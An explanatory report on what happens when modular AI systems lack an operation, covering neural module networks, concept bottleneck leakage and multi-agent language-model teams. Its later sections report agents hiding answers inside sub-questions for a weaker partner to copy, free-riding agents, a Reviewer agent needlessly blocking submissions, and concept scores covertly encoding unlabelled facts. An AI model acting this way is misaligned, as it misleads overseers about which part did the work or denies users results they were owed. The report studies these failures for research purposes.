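# Missing primitives in an agent's toolkit and where the unassigned work goes

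## What is a missing operation, and where can its work go?

Designers often build AI systems from parts that each do one job. A system that answers questions about sports reports may have one part that locates events in the text, another that sorts them and another that counts them. This makes the system easier to build and to check, since anyone can look at each part's output to see where an answer went wrong. This approach depends on the designer having listed every job the task requires, and designers sometimes leave one out.

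Suppose a report of an American football game describes a 3-yard touchdown, a 75-yard touchdown, a 2-yard touchdown and a 49-yard field goal, and a reader wants to know which touchdown was the longest. Answering takes two operations, finding the touchdowns and then sorting them by length to keep the longest. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) uses a question of this kind to explain what happens when the toolkit has "find" but no sorting step. The paper's system is a neural module network, which translates a question into a short program and runs each step with a learned module. When both operations are available, "find" returns all three touchdowns and the sorting step picks the 75-yard one. Without the sorting step, the program is just "find touchdown". If "find" returns every touchdown, as its name implies, the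 system gets the question wrong. The system can answer correctly only if "find" returns just the 75-yard play, and then the name no longer describes what the module does.

A decomposition is a designer's division of a task into operations, each assigned to a component. A component is any part with an assigned job, such as a module in a network (as here), a software tool, an agent in a team, or a step in a chain of reasoning. A primitive is an operation that the system can call without building it from others. A missing primitive is an operation that the task needs but the decomposition assigns to no component. A component absorbs work when it does work that the decomposition did not assign to it. For example, "find" absorbs the sorting if it learns to return only the longest touchdown.

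A primitive is missing only relative to a task. A toolkit of "find" and "count" has the operations needed to answer "how many touchdowns were there?" but lacks one needed to answer "which was the longest?".

### Three situations that look alike

The complaint that a system "has no operation for this" can describe three quite different situations.

In one case, the operation is inexpressible, meaning that no combination of the available primitives computes it. For example, a toolkit that can only add its inputs and fixed whole numbers cannot multiply two inputs x and y. Every program in it computes something of the form mx + ny + c, where m, n and c are fixed when the program is written, because adding two expressions of that form gives another. The product xy does not have that form, since setting y equal to x gives x², which eventually exceeds any linear function of x. More search or computing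 time will not make multiplication possible with this toolkit.

With a loop that repeats an addition as many times as an input specifies, a program can multiply x by y by adding up y copies of x, but this is slow. For two six-digit numbers it can take close to a million additions, while long multiplication takes 36 single-digit products and some carrying. For twelve-digit numbers, it can take up to a trillion additions, compared with 144 single-digit products. A system with a limit on its running time will never finish, and an observer who sees only that it returned nothing could easily conclude that it had no way to express multiplication.

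An operation can also be merely unassigned, meaning that some component could feasibly do it but nobody gave any component the job. Sorting is unassigned in the touchdown example. The yardages are in the text, the "find" module is a trained network that reads the text, and nothing in the module's construction stops it from favouring the largest number.

Sorting is inexpressible if "find" does only what its name says. If "find" returns every touchdown, no program made of "find" alone can return the longest. But "find" is a flexible network that may learn to do some of the sorting itself, which makes sorting unassigned rather than inexpressible. A hand-written function does only what its code specifies, while a trained module matches its description only as far as its training made it. The same missing operation can therefore make a task impossible in one system, while in another its work shifts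 unnoticed to an existing module.

The remedies also differ. An inexpressible operation needs a new primitive. One that uses too many resources may need only more resources or a shorter route. For an unassigned operation, someone has to decide what should perform it, preferably after checking whether a component already does. A bigger, more flexible network would be the wrong remedy if each component is meant to perform only its assigned operations, because flexibility lets a component absorb other work.

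### An example with two variables

Statisticians know a small, exact version of absorption as omitted-variable bias. Let some quantity y depend on two others:

y = 2a + 3b

Suppose that in the data b tends to follow a, averaging 0.5a. A modeller who has no record of b fits a line to a alone. For a given a, the average of y is 2a + 3(0.5a) = 3.5a, so the model learns a slope of 3.5. Of that slope, 2 is a's own contribution and 1.5 is b's work, which a has absorbed. In general the learned slope is

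2 + 3 × (the slope of b on a)

and the second term measures how much of b's work has moved.

The model is now as accurate as any model could be that sees only a. It will do equally well on fresh data from the same source, so an ordinary test gives no sign of trouble. Then conditions change, and b comes to average −0.5a. The true slope is now 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the model still uses 3.5. The figures for a = 10 show how far apart the two get:

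| How b relates to a | Average b | Average y | Forecast from a alone | Average forecast from a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b averages 0.5a, as in training | 5 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| b averages zero whatever a is | 0 | 20 | 35 | 20 |
| b averages −0.5a | −5 | 5 | 35 | 5 |

In the last row, the forecast based on *a* alone is seven times too high. A model that had learned separate weights of 2 and 3 for the two variables would still have made correct forecasts after the change.

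Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes the same pattern in deep learning, where it is called shortcut learning. A system learns statistical associations in its training data that produce correct answers, sometimes for the wrong reasons, and it makes errors when a situation differs from that data. The slope of 3.5 is about the simplest example of such a shortcut. It is the right number for forecasting y as long as b keeps following a, but it is wrong for someone who plans to raise a by one unit and hold b fixed, because y will then rise by 2.

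Putting b back does not automatically repair the model, either. Suppose b had been exactly 0.5a in every training case. Then any pair of weights fits perfectly if the weight on a plus half the weight on b equals 3.5. That includes the correct pair, 2 and 3, but also 3.5 and 0, which gives b no work, and 0.5 and 6, which gives b twice its correct weight. A designer who restores a missing component to a trained system faces a similar difficulty. If the final answer is the only training signal and was already right, nothing in training moves the work back to the restored component. The designer would need cases that distinguish the two jobs, or a way to train the restored component on its own output.

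### When the work moves and when the failure shows

Another part of the system seems to absorb the work of a missing operation only if it has the information the operation would use, has the capacity to perform the operation, and is under pressure to get the final answer right. These conditions are a summary of the cases, not a theorem, but they explain why some gaps cause an obvious breakdown and others don't.

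If b is unrelated to a in the two-variable example, the model has no information about b. The slope of b on a is zero, so the model learns a slope of 2 and none of b's work moves to a. Its contribution appears as error instead. If b has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the forecasts typically miss by about 3, and the modeller can see that something is missing.

Even when a contains all the information about b, the model may lack the capacity to use it. Let b equal a², with a spread evenly on both sides of zero. The model can only fit a straight line through the origin, so it again learns a slope of 2. At a = 4 it predicts 8, but the true value is 56. A model that could fit curves would have absorbed b completely.

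Pressure usually comes from end-task training, in which a designer trains all the components together and scores only the final answer. If the designer instead trains "find" by itself, on passages where someone has marked every touchdown, training doesn't reward it for singling out the longest. It returns three plays, and a reader who wanted one can see that a step is missing. In systems that aren't trained as a whole, the pressure can come from instructions, such as telling an agent to deliver a finished answer.

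Designers can remove a condition deliberately. Subramanian and colleagues do this with a module that counts objects in a picture, as the last step of programs such as "find the dogs, keep the black ones, count them". For each candidate region of the picture, the earlier modules output a probability that it shows a black dog. One version of the counting module is a learned network that also receives the regions' visual features. It has the information and the capacity to do the finding and filtering itself, and end-task training supplies the pressure, so it may learn to do so. Another version only adds up the probabilities. It receives no visual features and has no parameters to train, so a mistake by "find" makes the count wrong, and training can correct "find".

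Simply adding up the probabilities can produce wrong counts. If the filter gives each of twenty regions a 5% probability, the sum is one dog, even though there may be none. Candidate regions also overlap, so the same dog can be counted twice. A flexible module could have corrected these errors. A compromise version, with fewer than 300 adjustable parameters, learns to discount overlaps and low probabilities but still has no access to the visual features. Some absorption is therefore useful error correction, and a designer who blocks all of it has to find another way to correct the errors.

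When a condition is absent, the failure is visible only to someone who compares the final answer with the truth. A system that lacks the information can still produce an answer that looks complete, so checking only for completeness can miss the failure.

### Where the work ends up

When nobody assigned an operation, its work can go to several places:

- A neighbouring component. "Find" picks out the longest touchdown. Or, in the picture task, "find dogs" learns to locate only the black ones and leaves the filter after it with nothing to do.
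- A general-purpose component. Designers often add a catch-all for questions the toolkit does not cover. The text system of Subramanian and colleagues has one named "extract-answer", which reads an answer straight from the passage and bypasses every other module. It can answer questions that the specialised modules cannot. It also takes training away from them, because whenever the system chooses it, they learn nothing from that question.
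- The messages between components. In the phrase "red car", a module may attend only to the word "car" and still receive a representation with "red" mixed into it, because the underlying language model computes each word's representation from the whole sentence. The module then finds red cars, and the later step that should select the red ones is redundant. Concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then predict the answer from them, are open to the same problem.
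- Memorised cases. A child who knows the times tables up to twelve appears to have an operation for multiplying until someone asks for 13 × 17.
- A fabricated result. An agent with no means of looking up a price may report one anyway.
- People. The reader of the football report looks at three touchdowns and picks the longest without thinking of it as work. An operator tidies the data before the system sees it, or corrects the output afterwards.

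Of these, only the fabricated result leaves the operation entirely undone. Even with a memorised answer, someone worked it out earlier. The work can also go to more than one place. In the two-variable example, *a* took over the part of *b* that varied with it, and the rest of *b* remained as error.

Work that falls to people is the easiest to overlook, because a diagram of the system has no box for them. Mitchell gives an example from the 1980s, when companies invested in expert systems, programs built from rules that human specialists wrote down. The specialists relied on common sense without knowing it, so they left it out of the rules. Part of the competence stayed with them, and the programs turned out to be brittle and often could not adapt to new situations.

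### Earlier forms of the idea

Researchers worried about this long before anyone trained neural modules. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized "wishful mnemonics", his term for names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL given to parts of a program. Paine (2009), in a column that borrows the title of McDermott's essay, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, describes the fault as naming a thing after what the programmer would like it to do instead of what it does. McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed. As a remedy, in the passage that Mitchell quotes, he proposed calling the main loop G0034 and then seeing whether one could convince anybody that it implements some part of understanding.

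McDermott's renaming test also works well on a module named "find". He was criticizing programs that do less than their names imply. With absorption, a component can also do more than its name implies, or something else altogether. Renaming it G0034 exposes that too, because a reader then has only the output to go on. Mitchell extends the complaint to the names of benchmarks. A high score on the "General Language Understanding Evaluation" sounds like evidence of understanding, even when a model got it by using a shortcut.

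While McDermott wrote about labels, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) about the work that programmers were doing themselves. A program of the period might hold the facts that a person can sit on a chair and can stand on it, and reason from them. A programmer had already reduced the chair, with its particular shape and shadows, to those two facts. Brooks considered that reduction the hard part of intelligence, and complained that researchers did it by hand and left the machine little to do except search.

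Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) made a closely related case against two well-known programs: BACON, a model of scientific discovery, and the Structure-Mapping Engine, a model of analogy that looks for correspondences between two structured descriptions. They charged that researchers use what they already know about a problem to put the data into a nearly ideal form, and only then let the machine handle it (quoted in Moson, *Chapter 4 Salient Sentences*). Extracts from the same paper, collected in Harkness's *Salient Sentence Summary*, give the details. Kepler had many varieties of data and many ways to interpret them, whereas BACON started from a neat selection that its programmers had made with hindsight. The Structure-Mapping Engine was highly sensitive to somewhat arbitrary choices in the descriptions its users wrote for it, and in every published example those choices happened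 to suit the analogy. In this report's terms, both programs lacked a primitive for selecting what matters, and the programmers did that work.

Chalmers and colleagues anticipated the obvious defence, that a separate "representation module" could prepare the input some day and researchers could study the rest in the meantime. They rejected it because they held that perception cannot be separated from other thinking even in principle. That claim is much stronger than the observation that people had prepared the input, and does not follow from it. In *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) defended the Structure-Mapping Engine's general-purpose matching process and treated the criticism as an attack on the program's modularity. If they are right that building a description can be separated from using it, hand-made input stands in for a component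 that somebody can build later. If Chalmers and colleagues are right, no such component is possible, and a program divided this way will always need a person to do part of its thinking.

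## What happens when a module is left out of a jointly trained system?

Researchers have removed modules from a neural module network on purpose and measured what the remaining ones did, which makes it the best place to start. Take the sentence "All the dogs are black", which the network has to judge true or false of a picture. Its program for the sentence is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

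An object detector first proposes a few dozen boxes in the picture. "Find" gives each box a probability that it contains a dog, and "filter" keeps that probability high only where the dog is black. "Count" turns each set of probabilities into a number, and "equal" compares the two numbers. For a picture with one black dog and one brown dog, the counts are 2 and 1, so the sentence is false.

Usually nobody tells the network what the individual modules should output. End-task training scores only the final "true" or "false", so it accepts any division of labour that gets the answer right. Suppose "find dogs" learned to return only the dogs that are *not* black. "Filter black" would then have nothing to keep, and the program would compare the number of non-black dogs with zero. Those two numbers are equal exactly when every dog is black:

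| Dogs in the picture | Counts if "find" returns all dogs | Counts if "find" returns only non-black dogs | Answer either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two black | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 | True |
| One black, one brown | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 | False |
| Two brown | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | False |

Other sentences limit this freedom. "There are two dogs" also uses "find dogs", and a module that skips black dogs would give the wrong count. But "find" can often behave differently in the two sentences, because the representation of "dogs" contains information about the words around it. Subramanian and colleagues give an example in which finding and filtering had merged into a single module, and the network correctly judged "All the dogs are black" to be false even though its "find" had missed one of the dogs.

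### Removing the sorting modules

To test the effect of missing operations, Subramanian and colleagues used the text version of their system on DROP, a benchmark of questions about written passages that often require counting, sorting or arithmetic. They trained the system with all its modules and again without the ones that sort and compare, such as "find-max-num", which keeps the item with the largest number.

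To see what the modules were doing, they took 215 questions and marked by hand the phrases that each module ought to pick out. They call a close match module-wise faithfulness. A module such as "find" spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage. The error is

−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

where p₁ is the probability that landed on the first correct phrase, p₂ on the second, and so on. In the football report with three touchdowns, a "find" that puts a third of its probability on each scores 3.3 (with natural logarithms). If it puts 98% on the 75-yard touchdown and 1% on each of the others, it scores 9.2. Lower is better, but with three phrases to share the probability nothing can score below 3.3. The numbers are therefore useful mainly for comparing systems on the same questions.

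The answers themselves get an F1 score out of 100, which gives partial credit for partly correct answers.

| System | Answer F1 | Error, all modules | "Find" | "Filter" | "Find-num" and "find-date" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All modules, with supervision of some module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 10.7 | 7.6 |
| No sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 11.1 | 10.6 |
| All modules, no such supervision | 65.3 | 11.2 | 13.7 | 16.9 | 13.0 |

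The effect of removing the modules is the difference between the first two rows. The paper describes faithfulness as deteriorating to 8.4, which is true only if it started at 6.5, since a change from 11.2 to 8.4 would be an improvement. This wording implies that the reduced system kept the extra supervision, although the paper never states this.

The answers got slightly worse, by 1.9 points, but the modules got much worse. An increase of 2.0 in the error of "find" means that the probabilities it gives to the correct phrases, multiplied together, typically fell to about a seventh of what they were. The larger increases are also where one would expect, in the modules that supply the material for sorting. The error rose by 2.0 for "find" and by 3.0 for the modules that look up numbers and dates, but by only 0.4 for "filter".

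This is good evidence that removing an operation disturbs its neighbours more than the final score suggests, but weaker evidence that the neighbours took over the sorting. The error measures how far a module strayed, not in which direction. In the one example that the paper prints, "find" misses a 2-yard touchdown, the shortest in the passage. The module may have begun to favour long touchdowns, or it may simply have made a mistake. The F1 score also covers the whole development set, including questions that never needed sorting, so a small average drop could hide a large one on the questions that did. The results also include a faithfulness score for "find-max-num" in the reduced system, although the paper lists it among the modules it removed.

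The third row may matter more to a designer than the second. With every module present but no supervision of their outputs, the error was 11.2, which is worse than with modules missing. Completing the list of operations and then training only on final answers therefore leaves the larger problem unsolved. Where supervision was used, it was fairly crude, consisting of automatically extracted numbers and dates for two kinds of module. Yet "find" and "filter" improved as well, presumably because fixing what one module does leaves fewer ways to divide the remaining work among neighbouring modules.

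### Other ways for the work to move

The picture experiments show the same thing even with no module missing. Experts drew the correct boxes for 536 examples. Their faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1, with higher being better, and combines the share of a module's selected boxes that are correct with the share of correct boxes it selects. The best attainable score is 0.89, because the object detector does not always propose a suitable box.

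Subramanian and colleagues compared the three counting modules described earlier: a learned network that also takes the picture's visual features as input, a plain sum of probabilities, and a very small network that corrects for overlapping boxes.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness, all modules | "Find" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, a vision-and-language model without modules | 71.7 | n/a | n/a |
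| Learned counter that sees the picture | 71.2 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Plain sum | 68.4 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Overlap-correcting counter | 69.6 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Same, with neighbouring words hidden | 67.3 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Same, with "find" and "filter" pre-trained on labelled boxes | 69.6 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Same, with both changes | 68.7 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The learned counter is the most accurate of the modular systems, nearly level with LXMERT, but it is hardly modular in what its modules do. In one example, "find" outputs meaningless probabilities for most of the boxes, and the counter still returns the right number, three. The scores for module behavior depend on how strictly one treats near misses (a more lenient rule gives 0.25 for the learned counter and 0.62 for the last system in the table), but the learned counter comes last either way.

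Hiding the neighbouring words deals with the "red car" problem, a form of leakage, in which a component's output carries more information than it is meant to. For one sentence that also mentioned eating, "find llamas" selected no llamas, probably because it was selecting only llamas that were eating and there weren't any. Once the researchers hid the other words, it selected the llamas. Hiding the words lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, but also pre-training the modules recovered some of that loss.

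The text system's catch-all module, "extract-answer", covers jobs that have no tool of their own, as a shell does for a software agent. In a system trained without example programs, including it raised answer F1 from 60.8 to 63.5, but it also raised the overall error from 6.9 to 9.5 and the error of "find" from 8.1 to 13.3. The 2.7-point gain in F1 is real, but the specialised modules miss training as a result of including "extract-answer".

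All this comes from one paper and one kind of network, but broader experiments also find that separate modules don't reliably take on separate jobs. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) reports that, across about 20,000 trained models, modular systems trained end to end did somewhat better than single networks but fell well short of systems whose modules matched the rules behind the data, especially when there were many rules. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) found that modules in a small artificial network specialised only when parts of the environment were meaningfully separable, and mostly when the network had few resources to spare. The counting modules fit that pattern, since a counter that is too simple to find dogs has to rely on the "find" module to do it.

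### Does the hidden division of labour matter for new questions?

Even when all the answers are right, it may matter which module produced them. A system whose modules do their own jobs should cope better with questions that combine those jobs in new ways, though the evidence for this is mixed.

Subramanian and colleagues tried three such tests on pictures. In the first, they trained on short programs and tested on longer ones. In the second, they trained on programs with at most one "filter" and tested on programs with two or more. In the third, they kept "filter" and a module for relations between objects in separate training programs, then combined them in the test. The more faithful systems did no better, and if anything the least faithful one tended to generalise best.

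The result on DROP was very different. The text system was trained on questions that need a maximum or "greater than" and tested on questions that need a minimum or "less than", with the correct programs supplied in both cases. It scored 32.3 F1 without supervision of module outputs and 78.3 with it.

The gap may be so large because of what "find" returns. If it returns all the touchdowns, the system can get the shortest by swapping "maximum" for "minimum". But if "find" has learned to favour the longest touchdown, the swap doesn't work, because the shorter ones have already been removed. In the picture tests, by contrast, a counter that reads the whole image may not depend much on the earlier steps, so rearranging them does little harm. The DROP test doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness, however, because the supervised system was also given extra information in training about which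 numbers and dates mattered, and that might have helped by itself.

Finer division is not always better. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) varied how many jobs shared a module and tested the networks on unfamiliar combinations, such as a digit in a colour and size that had never occurred together in training. Modules that each handled a group of related jobs, such as all the colours, did better than either one module for everything or a separate module for every job. The grouping helped most at the stage that first processes the image. All the versions scored close to 100% on familiar combinations, so an ordinary test would not have shown the difference.

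### Teams of language models

Engineers now build similar systems out of whole language models. Each model gets a prompt that describes its job, and reinforcement learning can train the team on whether its final answer is correct. None of the studies below repeats the DROP experiment on such a team by removing an operation and then training the remaining agents together. Some train a complete team and report that its roles erode, while others remove an agent or its instructions without any training.

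Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, trained two models together on questions that take several steps to answer. A "decomposer" with 7 billion parameters reads the question and some supporting passages, then writes simpler sub-questions. A much weaker "solver" with 0.5 billion parameters answers them. During training, accuracy rose from about 0.24 to 0.55, but the share of sub-questions that contained the correct answer also rose, from 0.14 to 0.60. The decomposer was solving the problem itself, and the solver was copying the answer.

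The researchers then added a penalty for leaving the role. The penalty compares a model's next-word predictions under its role prompt with those under a neutral prompt, and keeps the difference close to what it was before training. With the penalty, the share of planted answers stayed at 0.14 and accuracy reached only 0.30. Averaged over three runs, 86% of the improvement disappeared.

That figure depends on the penalty's strength. When Cao and colleagues varied it, accuracy fell at middle strengths and partly recovered, to 0.35, at the strongest setting, even though planted answers were becoming rarer. The penalty itself therefore seems to cause some of the loss. Still, most of what looked like a team learning to cooperate was one member doing the other's work.

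Answering the sub-questions was the solver's job from the start, so the problem here is a poorly followed role, not a missing operation. The difference is smaller than it seems, though, because the solver was often too weak to answer a properly written sub-question, and an operation is effectively missing if the component assigned to it can't perform it.

In a second team from the same study, a "reader" was supposed to answer yes-or-no questions from a retrieved passage. The researchers tested this by replacing the passage with one that implied the opposite answer, for example by moving a Californian mountain to Nevada. The reader followed the altered passage 86% of the time before training and 54% afterwards, close to the 51% expected of a reader that ignores passages. It had learned to answer from memory. The retrieved passages were sometimes wrong, so memory was often the safer source,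 and the reward did not depend on where an answer came from. When this reader was held to its role, accuracy was 0.38 instead of 0.45, a much smaller loss than in the first team. In a separate comparison of penalty strengths, a mild penalty improved accuracy.

Work can also shift because an agent stops contributing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, a system in which a "meta-thinking" agent plans and monitors the solution of a maths problem and a "reasoning" agent carries out the steps. To measure each agent's influence, they blocked the model's attention to one message and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. Both agents mattered early in training, but the reasoning agent's influence later fell towards zero. The reasoning agent often produced blank messages or repeated what the meta-thinking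 agent had written, so the meta-thinking agent was left with nearly all the reasoning.

They trace this partly to a detail of the training formula, which divides the learning signal from each conversation by its number of turns. If a two-turn conversation and a six-turn conversation both reach the right answer, each turn in the short one gets about three times the weight. Conversations with an idle agent tended to be shorter, so training favoured them. (The paper argues that the formula also goes easier on short conversations that end in a wrong answer. Going by the formula, it should be the reverse: each turn of the short one gets the larger penalty.)

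ReMA did not benefit from the shift. Its score on a set of 500 maths problems went from 75.0 before training to 74.4 after, a difference of three problems. Across seven benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 52.0, while a single agent trained by a similar method averaged 55.1. After Zhang and colleagues removed the division by number of turns, rewarded messages that influenced what came next, and let the reasoning agent discard its earlier attempts and start again, the average rose to 58.4. Shifting work to the decomposer probably helped because the decomposer was fourteen times the size of the solver and more capable. ReMA's two agents are the same model with different prompts, so moving work from one to the other gains nothing.

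Here too, every operation had an owner, but one owner stopped doing its share. This seems to be a common problem. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding under a shared reward among the recurring failures in such teams.

### Taking away the instructions, or the agent

*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) involved no training and changed only the prompts. Each team had a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer, all using the same model, and worked on competition maths and college science problems. In one version, each agent had the usual instructions for its role, including a rule that the Planner must not give a final answer. In the other, all three received the same short prompt telling them to solve the problem together and give their current best answer.

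Depending on the model, all three agents gave their own final answer in 0% to 12% of first rounds on the maths problems with roles, and in 88% to 97% without them. Most of the change came from the Planner, which had not given an answer before only because of the one rule. Some of it is also an artefact of the new prompt, which asks every agent for an answer. Yet without roles, the team's first submitted answer on the maths problems was about as accurate for two of the models and 5 percentage points more accurate for the third.

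The roles mattered more after a wrong answer. An outside evaluator that knew the solution told the team whether its submission was correct and, if it wasn't, gave a hint. But the team could submit an answer only if the third agent approved it, and an agent with Reviewer instructions often refused. With the model gemma-4, the team with roles recovered from 22% of its failures on the maths problems, and the team without roles recovered from 61%. In 84 of the 316 failed runs with roles, the team never submitted anything. When the researchers kept the role prompts but submitted the answer in every round without requiring approval, recovery on a sample of 400 problems rose from 20% to 61%. Removing the roles had therefore helped largely because the Reviewer had been blocking too many submissions.

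Yang and colleagues also tried enforcing the roles with a message format in which the Planner had no field for an answer. The Planner stopped giving answers, but another model that judged a sample of these runs still found no real division of labour in 7% to 19% of first rounds. The plain-sum counter in the picture experiments stuck to counting because it couldn't see the picture, whereas the Planner could see the whole problem and could still work out the solution without a field for it. Between 8% and 17% of runs with the enforced format never finished, because the agents kept breaking it.

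None of this removed an operation the teams needed. Any of the three agents could solve the whole problem, with or without instructions, so the study is about how well agents keep to their roles.

*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on language models of what happens when a component is really absent. Its experiments removed one or more members from teams of specialised agents, all based on GPT-5.4, without retraining the rest. When an agent had a job that no other agent had, such as the coder in a programming team or the orchestrator that hands out subtasks, the team scored low or zero without it. A second agent with the same job added nothing, as in an office-work team with two identical email generalists. Removing the agent that contributed least to the office-work teams raised the success rate by 3.5 percentage points.

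So in these teams, the loss of an agent with a unique role was usually noticeable. The other agents could presumably write code, since they were the same model as the coder, but they had their own prompts and tools, and no training had rewarded them for stepping in. The orchestrator is a less clear case because a team without one may be unable to run at all, and then we can't tell from its failure whether the other agents could have done the planning.

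Agents sometimes step in for a missing member without being trained to. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, put seven working models and one that returned only error messages into a group chat and asked them to plan a food-delivery app. In 21 runs of the basic set-up, agents reacted to the broken member 13 times, all within 6 runs. They only noted its absence in eight cases, reassigned its tasks in three, and took over its work in two. The agents had no fixed roles and nobody scored the plans, so the study shows that spontaneous takeovers happen but not whether they help.

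To find out what a team loses without one of its agents, someone has to remove the agent and run the team, because language models don't reliably predict the result. Lu and colleagues tested such predictions on teams working on tasks from the game Minecraft. The predictions disagreed with the real runs in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the models predicted success for smaller teams that failed. Newer and larger models weren't consistently more accurate.

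## Can a component's output carry work that nobody assigned to it?

The "red car" problem arose because modules pass each other long lists of numbers, which leave plenty of room for extra information. Concept bottleneck models are a stricter test because, in the basic version, each component outputs a single number with a stated meaning, such as the probability that a bird's wing is black.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built two kinds of these models. One identifies a bird as one of 200 species from 112 yes-or-no attributes. The other grades arthritis in knee x-rays. Its first stage estimates ten things a radiologist would look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and its second stage calculates the grade from those estimates alone. A radiologist who notices that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite that estimate,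 and the second stage will recalculate the grade. The ability to make such corrections, called interventions, is much of the reason for building these models.

There are three ways to train the two stages:

- Independent training. The first stage learns to predict the concepts from the picture, and the second learns to predict the answer from the true concepts, as people have labelled them.
- Sequential training. The first stage learns in the same way, but the second learns from the first stage's predictions, including its mistakes.
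- Joint training. Both stages learn together, minimising (error on the answer) + λ × (error on the concepts). A large λ means strong concept supervision, and λ = 0 is plain end-task training.

On the birds, joint training misidentified the species in 19.9% of test pictures, compared with 24.0% for independent training and 24.3% for sequential training. An ordinary network without concepts got 17.5% wrong. Joint training does better than the other two methods because the first stage can adjust its concepts to suit the final answer, but the concepts may then no longer match their labels.

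### When is a list of concepts complete?

A list of concepts is a decomposition, and if the list omits a useful concept, the operation of detecting that concept is missing. Researchers define a complete list using mutual information, which is how much learning one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Two unrelated things have zero mutual information.

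A list is complete when someone who already knows the true value of every concept would learn almost nothing more about the answer by looking at the picture:

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

Here Y is the answer, X is the picture or other input, and C is the full set of true concepts.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an artificial task. The answer Y is "yes" if at least two of three facts hold, and each fact holds half the time, independently of the others. With all three facts on the list C, I(Y; X | C) is zero. If the third fact is removed, the first two still settle the answer when they agree. Half the time they disagree, and the answer depends on the third, which leaves a full bit of uncertainty. I(Y; X | C) is therefore half a bit on average, provided that the input X reveals the third fact.

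### How one number can carry two facts

The concept "wing is black" is either true or false, and for a black-winged bird, any probability above 0.5 counts as correct. The exact value can therefore encode something else. A model could give 0.83 to black-winged birds with a hooked bill and 0.97 to those with a straight one. The second stage could then infer bill shape from the probability, even if "hooked bill" is not on the list of concepts. A user would take 0.83 to mean that the model is fairly sure the wing is black, and counting concept errors would not reveal the extra information.

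Leakage can occur even when the list of concepts is complete. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained models on a task with two concepts, where the answer is y = c₁ OR c₂. When they trained the stages independently and rounded the concepts to 0 or 1, the predictions for concept 1 clustered near 0 and 1, apart from some uncertain cases near 0.5. With joint training and the weight on concept supervision, λ, set to 1, the values also varied with the other concept and with the answer. With λ = 0.01, they resembled the answer more than they resembled concept 1. When c₁ is false and c₂ is true, the value for concept 1 should be low, but the answer is "yes", so raising that value can reduce a weakly supervised model's loss.

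Stronger supervision reduces the leakage, but in these experiments the leakage levelled off above zero as λ grew. At very high values of λ, the models sometimes failed to learn the task or began to leak more again.

Leakage can occur even when the first stage never sees the answers. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a first stage to output the probability that a picture shows a handwritten 4 and the probability that it shows a 5, using pictures that contained neither. They then trained a second stage to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two probabilities. True concept labels would be useless here because both are always "no", so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The probabilities helped because they depend on how much a picture looks like a 4 or a 5, which differs from digit to digit. Only the second stage was trained on the odd-or-even answers, and it learned to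 use information that was already in the first stage's output.

Sometimes the second stage lacks an operation the task needs. Debot and Marra (2025) give an example in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, where the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. Designers often choose a second stage that only adds up weighted concepts, because people can read the weights. No choice of weights can compute this answer, so the model can be accurate only if an earlier part combines the concepts. When Parisini and colleagues made tasks too complicated for an additive second stage, leakage rose in seven of nine groups of models.

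Their example of the danger is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. If the biopsy contains signs of spread, the model may learn during training to encode them in the number for tumour grade. A clinician who corrects the grade then also erases what the model had inferred about spread, and the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to grade.

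### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In concepts-task leakage, a predicted concept contains more information about the answer than the true concept does. In interconcept leakage, it contains more information about the other concepts than it should. Their score for the first kind, for concept i, is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where ĉᵢ is the predicted concept, cᵢ is the true one and H(y) is the total uncertainty in the answer. In the OR task, if each concept is true half the time and independent of the other, H(y) is 0.81 bits and the true concept 1 supplies 0.31 of them, or 38%. If the predicted concept became a copy of the answer, it would supply 100%, and the score would be 0.62.

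The interconcept score, ICL, does the same for pairs of concepts. It is the mutual information between two predicted concepts minus that between the two true ones, with both terms scaled by the concepts' own uncertainty. The subtraction accounts for concepts that really are related.

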